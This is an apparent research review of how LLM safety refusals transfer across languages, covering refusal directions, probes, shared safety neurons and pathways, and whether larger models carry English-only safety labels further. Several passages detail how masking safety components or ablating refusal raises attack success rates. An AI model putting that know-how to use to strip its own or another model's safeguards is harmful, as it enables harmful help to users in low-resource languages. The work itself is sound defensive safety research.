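A model might fail to activate the refusal direction because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm without connecting it to refusal. To distinguish these cases, *Minionese* used 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless version of similar length and structure, in 18 languages. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's activations. It measured the probe's performance with AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

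In the top three resource groups, the probe's AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. These groups include Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, where refusals were already much less common than in better-resourced languages. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the translated harmful requests in Swahili, even though the information needed to recognise the harm was available inside the model. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe was close to chance in the later layers, so the failure to refuse there seems to start with the model not understanding the request.

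Swahili also had an unusually low silhouette score. The two measures can disagree because the silhouette score uses the whole distance between requests, while a probe can use only the differences that are useful for classification. *Minionese* also reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in the lowest-resource languages is nearly perpendicular to the English one, much as Oppong and colleagues found.

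If this account is right, the shared-meaning argument fails at different steps in different languages. The model does not form a usable representation of harm when the harmful request is in Yoruba, whereas it does form one in Swahili, but safety training has not connected that representation to refusal.

The probe results are correlational, though, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. The two versions of each request also differ mainly in their harmful phrase, so the probe may be detecting alarming words rather than a representation of what the user wants. The 96% is probably higher than the true rate of harmful help, because every answer that the judge did not classify as a refusal counted as a success, including irrelevant ones.

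### Strengthening the direction in English and Arabic

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested whether a direction taken from one language can increase refusals in another. Their method, rank-one safety injection, requires no further training. It makes a small permanent change to a model's weights so that its activations move further along the refusal direction, which comes from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They tried directions from English and Arabic and measured the share of harmful requests each model handled safely.

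| Model | Test language | Unchanged | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Yi-6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Yi-6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B started at 95.8% in English and 98.0% in Arabic, and reached 100% in both with either direction.

In Yi, 50 English pairs more than doubled the rate of safe answers in Arabic, which is causal evidence that the model's refusals in the two languages have something in common. The Arabic direction worked well in English but left nearly half of harmful Arabic requests without a safe answer. Perhaps Arabic requests start further from the point at which Yi refuses, so a push large enough in English is too small in Arabic.

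Abu Shairah and colleagues also checked for over-refusal. With the safety injection, Yi still complied with 97.7% of harmless requests from Alpaca, an English dataset, down from 99.6% without it. They report no such check in Arabic, so a general reluctance to answer could explain part of the improvement there.

### Neurons and pathways that languages share

A direction describes the combined activity of many parts of a model. Two research teams tried to identify the parts themselves. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, a different group from the Stanford team, looked at attention, the part of a model that determines how earlier words affect the current one. They defined a neuron as a single row or column of the attention weights and selected them in three steps:

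1. For each neuron, they measured how much the model's output changed when the neuron was off. They used 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with normal answers.
2. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on the harmful set and removed any that were also in the top 3% for the harmless set. The rest were that language's safety neurons.
3. They compared each language's safety neurons with the English ones. Neurons on both lists were shared safety neurons, which made up less than 0.3% of the total.

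In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead searched the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They also linked safety neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if changing one affected the other more than changing a random neuron did. These links formed a language's safety pathways, and those also found in English were the shared pathways.

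Both teams then masked the components by disabling them or replacing their activity with its average on harmless requests. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the average ASR on translated AdvBench requests.

| Study and model | All of a language's safety components | Only those shared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | +25.9 | +9.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | +36.8 | +6.3 |
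| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | +50.2 | +59.1 |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | +28.9 | +21.3 |

Masking an equal number of random components changed the rate by less than 3 points. The judge counted only answers that served the harmful purpose, so general damage to the model's language is unlikely to explain the increases. These results are causal evidence that refusals in other languages depend partly on components that also support refusals in English.

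It is much less clear how much refusals in other languages depend on these shared components. Zhang and colleagues say masking the shared neurons has an effect comparable to masking all the safety neurons, but in Llama the effects were 6 and 37 points. The shared set is smaller, and their averages for the full set also include English, but the gap is still large. In the pathway study, masking only the shared part did more damage to Qwen than masking the whole set. One team found its components in attention and the other in the feed-forward layers, so neither team's components can be the only place where safety resides.

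Both teams also report that attack success rates were lower in languages with more shared components. This correlation could arise because models are generally better at languages with more training text.

### Training only the shared components

If the shared components connect English refusals to other languages, training them should improve safety in those languages. Both teams adjusted only the English safety components, less than 1% of each model's parameters, on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. For comparison, they trained an equal number of random components on the same data. These are the average attack success rates on MultiJail:

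| Study and model | Before | Random components | English safety components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Miao and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

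Training the selected components worked better in every case, but the advantage varied. In the pathway study, training random components gave Llama most of the same improvement, so the translated labels probably mattered more there than the choice of components.

Safety also improved in languages outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on every language in their set except Bengali, and its attack success rate in Bengali fell from about 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the test. Miao and colleagues left out each of five languages in turn, and Gemma's average on MultiJail in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In both experiments, the training data still included several languages besides English.

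Zhang and colleagues also trained the same neurons on the English data alone, which is closer to the situation of a developer with English-only labels.

| Model | Test | Before | English data only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
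| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |

For Llama, the recovered share was about 0.77 on AdvBench and 0.70 on MultiJail; the values are approximate because the averages include English. For Qwen, English data recovered much less, and Gemma became considerably more dangerous after training on refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stable transfer requires data in other languages. But the multilingual runs also had more examples, and Gemma's increase was large enough that the training run may have damaged the model.

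Both papers also appear to contain reporting errors, so small differences between their results deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues swap the two tests' starting rates for Llama in Korean and Bengali between one part of the paper and another. Miao and colleagues report a final MultiJail rate of 8.3% for Qwen in two comparisons, but give a starting rate of 15.2% in one and 28.1% in the other.

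Neither team tested whether training on English labels affects other languages through the shared components. Researchers could test this by training a model on English-only labels twice, once normally and once with the shared components frozen. If freezing them removed the improvement in Bengali but not in English, that would show that refusals transfer through these components.

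## Whether larger models transfer English safety labels better

If refusals transfer through internal representations that languages share, larger models (those with more parameters) may transfer English safety labels better, because they usually represent more languages well. If so, the language gap should narrow as models grow, even if developers keep writing safety labels only in English. The most direct comparison so far suggests the opposite, but it covers only one pair of models.

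### The argument from size

1. Larger models understand more languages, and understand them better.
2. A model that understands a request better is more likely to recognise that it is harmful.
3. A model that recognises harm refuses.
4. So English-only labels should reduce harmful answers in other languages more in a larger model.

The first premise has good support. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their two refusal-ablated Llama models on the knowledge questions of Global MMLU before retraining them. The 8B model (8 billion parameters) answered 64.5% correctly in English and 46.5% on average in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian. The 70B model scored 80.9% in English and 68.5% on average in the other three languages. It did better in every language, and its gap between English and the other languages was 12 points, compared with 18 for the 8B model.

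*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classification in African languages, found that larger models did significantly better than smaller ones and called scale a "multilingual safety buffer". The benefit varied by language, with error rates of 24% in Swahili and 32% in Zulu but 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The paper concludes that scale can't fully replace safety data written by local experts.

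The third premise is the weakest. A classifier only has to label requests, but a chatbot also has to refuse the harmful ones. In the *Minionese* experiments, Qwen2.5-7B rarely refused harmful Swahili requests, although its activations contained the information needed to identify them. Safety training has to connect identifying a harmful request to refusing it, and larger models would transfer English labels better only if that connection also extended further beyond English than in smaller models. The first two premises could be true even if it did not.

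A larger model's better command of a language can also make it more dangerous, because it can give more capable harmful answers. The ASR is the product of two shares:

ASR = share of harmful requests not refused × share of those answers that give harmful help

A larger model can refuse more harmful requests than a small one and still have a higher attack success rate (ASR), because more of the answers it does give are coherent enough to help. Suppose a small model refuses 40% of harmful Slovenian requests and gives helpful answers to 30% of the rest. Its ASR is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If a larger model refuses 60% but gives helpful answers to 90% of the rest, its ASR is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, twice that of the small model.

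The ablated Llama models fit this pattern. In the six low-resource languages of RefusEU, the 70B model started with an average ASR of 68.7% and the 8B model with 59.0%, though the ablation may have worked better on the larger model. This problem mostly affects comparisons of finished models. If training leaves the second share unchanged, that share multiplies every rate in the transfer ratio and the recovered share equally, so it cancels out of both.

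### Wrong labels and labels in one language

Research on weak-to-strong generalization also bears on how size affects learning from imperfect labels. The term describes a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up better than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They worked with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family in three steps:

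1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, including some wrongly.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows how far the student gets from the small model's accuracy towards that estimate:

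PGR = (student − small model) / (larger model with correct labels − small model)

If the three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. PGR rose with student size on 22 language classification tasks and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it fell as the student grew. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Even in this setting, a larger student is not always better at going beyond its labels, and the data most like safety labels gave the poorest results.

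The small model labels examples from the whole task but gets some wrong, whereas English-only safety labels can all be correct and still cover just one language. Transfer from English therefore depends on what *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls "coverage expansion", in which a student extends what it learns from its labels to cases they don't cover. The paper distinguishes this from "pseudo-label correction", in which the student overcomes errors in the labels.

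This difference limits what we can learn from the results on size. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced the small model's mistakes less often, perhaps because those mistakes were hard to fit. Correct English labels contain no such mistakes, so resistance to errors would not by itself make a larger model refuse in every language rather than only in English.

Later theory has the same limited relevance. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits on the student come from the weaker model and the training objective, and too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. Even if the English labels had no errors, the student could still answer harmfully in Slovenian. The theory applies more directly to machine-translated labels, which cover the target language but may be wrong if the translation changed the request.

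Burns and colleagues also describe a closer parallel, which they call easy-to-hard generalization, where the supervisor labels easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled. In cross-lingual transfer, English requests would be the labelled examples and Slovenian requests the unlabelled ones.

### Spanish as a test for reward models

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA reward models to choose the better of two answers, then tested them on a different kind of data. In two cases, they trained the models on ordinary instruction data and tested them on Spanish, once with Spanish instructions and once with Spanish answers. Neither test measured refusal.

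They also wanted to distinguish a failure to generalize from poor knowledge of Spanish. Their "elicitation" score divides the accuracy of a model trained on the original data by the accuracy it can reach when trained on the new data. If a reward model scores 66% on Spanish after the original training and 88% after Spanish training, elicitation is 0.75. The recovered share is similar, but it subtracts the starting rate from both results, so it is zero if English labels have no effect. Elicitation can be well above zero without learning, because guessing between two answers is right half the time.

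Across the 69 shifts, the effect of model size depended on the type of shift. Accuracy improved with size on "extreme" shifts, which include both Spanish tests, but this is an average over a mixed group that also includes a shift from programming to American history. Average accuracy did not improve with size on "probing" shifts, which test whether the model learned an unintended rule that also fitted its training data. Transfer of English safety labels resembles both types, because the language changes, as in the Spanish tests, and the narrower rule of refusing only in English also fits the training data.

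For their final set, Clymer and colleagues chose 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly, including the test with Spanish answers but not the one with Spanish instructions. This suggests that even a language with plenty of text can cause difficulty, at least for models from 2023. In some of the other shifts, replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples of the new kind changed the result dramatically. A few labels in a target language might therefore have a large effect, though Clymer and colleagues did not test this with refusals.

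### RefusEU at two sizes

RefusEU allows a more direct comparison, because Krasnodębska and colleagues trained both ablated Llama models on the same refusal data. These are the average ASRs in the six high-resource and six low-resource languages:

| Languages of the labels | Triples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ablated model) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
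| English | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

After English-only training, the 70B model's ASR in the low-resource languages was almost three times the 8B model's. With labels in all 12 languages, the 70B model was much the safer of the two. The recovered shares for the low-resource group are:

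- 8B: (58.99 − 3.29) / (58.99 − 5.98) = 55.70 / 53.01, or about 105%
- 70B: (68.69 − 9.06) / (68.69 − 0.77) = 59.63 / 67.92, or about 88%

The transfer ratio was also lower for the larger model, at 0.87 compared with 0.96. Even with an 88% share, the 70B model gave nearly 12 times as many harmful answers as it did after training in all 12 languages.

The larger model did worse only in certain languages. In the five high-resource languages other than English, the recovered share was about 98% for both models. Within the low-resource group, Slovak and Slovenian account for about four fifths of the difference between the models. The 70B model's ASR was 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, but only 3.2% in Czech, a close relative of Slovak. A general inability to understand Slovak is therefore unlikely to explain the higher Slovak rate.

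### What the recovered share leaves out

The 8B model's share is more than 100%, so its 12-language result isn't the best the model could achieve. The mix without English did better, and measured against that run, the 8B model's share is 99%. The 70B model did best with all 12 languages, but a larger or better set might have lowered its ASR further.

The 12-language set also has 12 times as many triples as the English one, so the recovered share combines the effect of more languages with the effect of more data. The high-resource mix helps separate the two effects because it has six times as many triples as the English set but none in a low-resource language. It still cut the 70B model's low-resource ASR from 9.06% to 5.18%, nearly half of the full set's improvement. Some of the 70B model's apparent gain from Slovak or Latvian labels may therefore come from having more labels, or more varied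 ones.

The single-language runs avoid this problem because they use equal amounts of data, and in them English labels did about as well as labels in the language being tested. But Krasnodębska and colleagues ran them only on the 8B model, so there is no such comparison for the model that seems to need labels in other languages more.

The two models may also have received different numbers of weight updates. In the published settings, each processor handled one triple at a time, the weights were updated every second step, and the 70B runs used twice as many machines. If every processor worked on different triples, English-only training updated the 8B model about 360 times and the 70B model about 180 times, at the same learning rate. The 70B model still reached an ASR of 0.05% in English, but transfer to Slovenian might need longer training. The ablated 70B model had also written the rejected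 answers in RefusEU, so it trained on its own harmful answers, while the 8B model trained on another model's.

With 1,400 test requests per language, sampling error in each low-resource average is well under a point. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, and it was not measured. Removing the English triples from the full set lowered the 8B model's low-resource ASR by 3.1 points but raised the 70B model's by 2.1. These opposite effects have no obvious explanation, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be noise, including the one that puts the 8B model's result above 100%. The 70B model's 8.3-point gain from the full set is less likely to be noise.

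### Whether the 8B model looks safer because it changes language

After English-only training, the 70B model answered almost every request in the language of the request, but the 8B model did so for only about half of the requests in low-resource languages. The 8B model could look safer simply because it switched to English, the language in which it was trained to refuse.

The published rates allow a rough test. Suppose every harmful answer from the 8B model was in the language of the request. Dividing the model's ASR by the share of its answers in that language then gives the highest possible ASR among those answers.

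| Language | 8B, ASR | 8B, answers in that language | 8B, highest possible ASR among them | 70B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.0% | 75.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Czech | 2.4% | 40.8% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 23.4% | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 2.1% | 43.7% | 4.8% | 19.8% |
| Lithuanian | 3.4% | 57.7% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 53.2% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Mean | 3.3% | 49.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |

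On this assumption, the 8B model's average rises to 7.7%, and most of its advantage disappears. The change of language could account for the entire difference in Slovak, but probably not in Slovenian, where at most 4.8% of the 8B model's answers were harmful, compared with 19.8% of the 70B model's. It could still explain the Slovenian difference if the 8B model tended to change language on exactly the requests it would otherwise have answered harmfully.

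Results from the other 8B runs are just as mixed. Across the 12 runs that each used labels in one language, those that answered in Slovak more often tended to have a higher Slovak ASR (r = 0.66), but there was no such correlation for Slovenian. About 70% of answers to prompts in low-resource languages were in the right language with both the full set and the set without English, but the ASR was 6.0% with the full set and 2.9% without English. However, Krasnodębska and colleagues report that enforcing the right language can make smaller models such as the 8B less safe.

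The refusal may also cause the switch to English, because every refusal in the model's training data was in English. If so, forcing the model to write in Slovak would produce a refusal in Slovak. The published percentages can't distinguish this explanation from the reverse, in which the model refuses only because it has switched to English.

The larger model did keep more of its usefulness. On the small set of ordinary tasks, its average correctness in the low-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.48 out of 5 after English-only training, a smaller drop than the 8B model's. The comparison is rough because these scores likely contain reporting errors.

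### Released models of different sizes

Released models give a different picture. The RefusEU rows below average the six low-resource languages, and the MSafeTemp rows average all the translated ones.

| Smaller and larger model | Test | ASR in English | ASR in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B and 70B | RefusEU | 0.6%, 3.3% | 18.5%, 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B and 14B | RefusEU | 6.7%, 3.1% | 16.6%, 3.7% |
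| Apertus Instruct, 8B and 70B | MSafeTemp, HarmBench part | 8.5%, 8.5% | 10.1%, 13.0% |
| Apertus Instruct, 8B and 70B | MSafeTemp, WildGuardMix part | 4.3%, 3.2% | 10.5%, 14.2% |

In the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was far safer in the low-resource languages, and its language gap was close to one point or less. Krasnodębska and colleagues report a second low-resource average of 17.88% for Llama 70B, but this appears to be a mistake because the individual rates beside it average 5.3%.

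These results don't show that the larger models transferred English labels better. The 70B model was safer than the 8B model after ablation and training in all 12 languages, as it was among the released Llamas, for which Meta reported multilingual safety training. After English-only training, the ablated 8B model was safer. Larger models may plausibly benefit more from multilingual labels, but that is a different advantage from needing only English ones. English-only training also brought the ablated 8B model's ASR in the low-resource languages well below the released 8B's, while the ablated 70B model's ASR ended up about twice that of its released version.

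Apertus showed the opposite pattern in the results from Neuwinger and colleagues. The language gap was larger for the 70B model than for the 8B model on both the HarmBench requests (4.5 points compared with 1.6) and the WildGuardMix requests (11.0 points compared with 6.2). On localized requests, however, the 70B model's ASR was about half the 8B model's in the HarmBench part (6.0% compared with 12.2%) and slightly higher in the WildGuardMix part (9.3% compared with 8.7%).

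In the HarmBench part, the larger Apertus also refused fewer harmless requests than the 8B model, 5.3% compared with 10.2%. Its separation score, which is 100 minus the sum of the ASR and the over-refusal rate, was 81.7 on translated requests, and the 8B model's was 79.7. In the WildGuardMix part, the larger model scored 78.3 and the 8B model 77.3. So the larger model was slightly better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests but more willing to answer both. This fits the first two premises of the argument from size and goes against the third.

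The strongest commercial models add little to the comparison. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their sizes. Their good scores in four languages could also come from multilingual labels or something else rather than size.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A convincing experiment would train at least four sizes from one model family, all pretrained on the same text. Before the experiment, the models would follow instructions in all the test languages but would have had no safety training, as in the proposed test for reactivation. The 8B and 70B versions of Apertus could be a starting point, since Neuwinger and colleagues have already tried safety training on the pretrained 8B version.

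Researchers would then give separate copies of each model different labels:

| Labels | What the run would measure |
|---|---|
| English only | Transfer at each size |
| The same number in the target language | Whether English labels work as well as the language's own |
| The same total, spread over many languages | The effect of variety with no extra data |
| A much larger multilingual set | An approximate ceiling |
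| English with 1% in the target language | Whether a few examples are enough |

The harmful requests, the number of updates and the judge would stay the same. The preferred and rejected answers would come from a model outside the family, so that no model trained on its own answers. Repeating each combination with several random seeds would show whether a difference of 3 points is larger than the variation between runs.

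Researchers also have to vary model size and knowledge of the language separately. They could pretrain two models of the same size on different amounts of Slovenian text. If transfer depends on understanding the language, the model trained on more Slovenian should transfer safety behavior better, and a larger model should have little advantage over a smaller one that does equally well on a Slovenian comprehension test. If the larger model still transferred safety behavior better, something else about size would have to explain it.

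Besides the usual checks for confused answers, answers in the wrong language and over-refusal, the researchers could measure the model's preferences without asking it to write anything. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) does this by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. Here, the two answers would be a refusal and a harmful answer, both in fluent Slovenian. A model couldn't do well on this test by switching to English or producing nonsense. But it might respond differently when writing its own answer, so the researchers would need to measure both its preferences and its written answers.

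Running the whole experiment on small models would take less compute, but evidence is mixed on whether the results would hold for larger models. Across the 69 shifts tested by Clymer and colleagues, the 13B model's accuracy correlated strongly with the 30B model's (r = 0.95). After English-only training on RefusEU, however, the attack success rates of the 8B and 70B models across the 12 languages correlated only weakly (r = 0.32). Slovenian had one of the 8B model's lower rates and the 70B model's highest, so an experiment on small models alone could have missed the larger model's worst failure.
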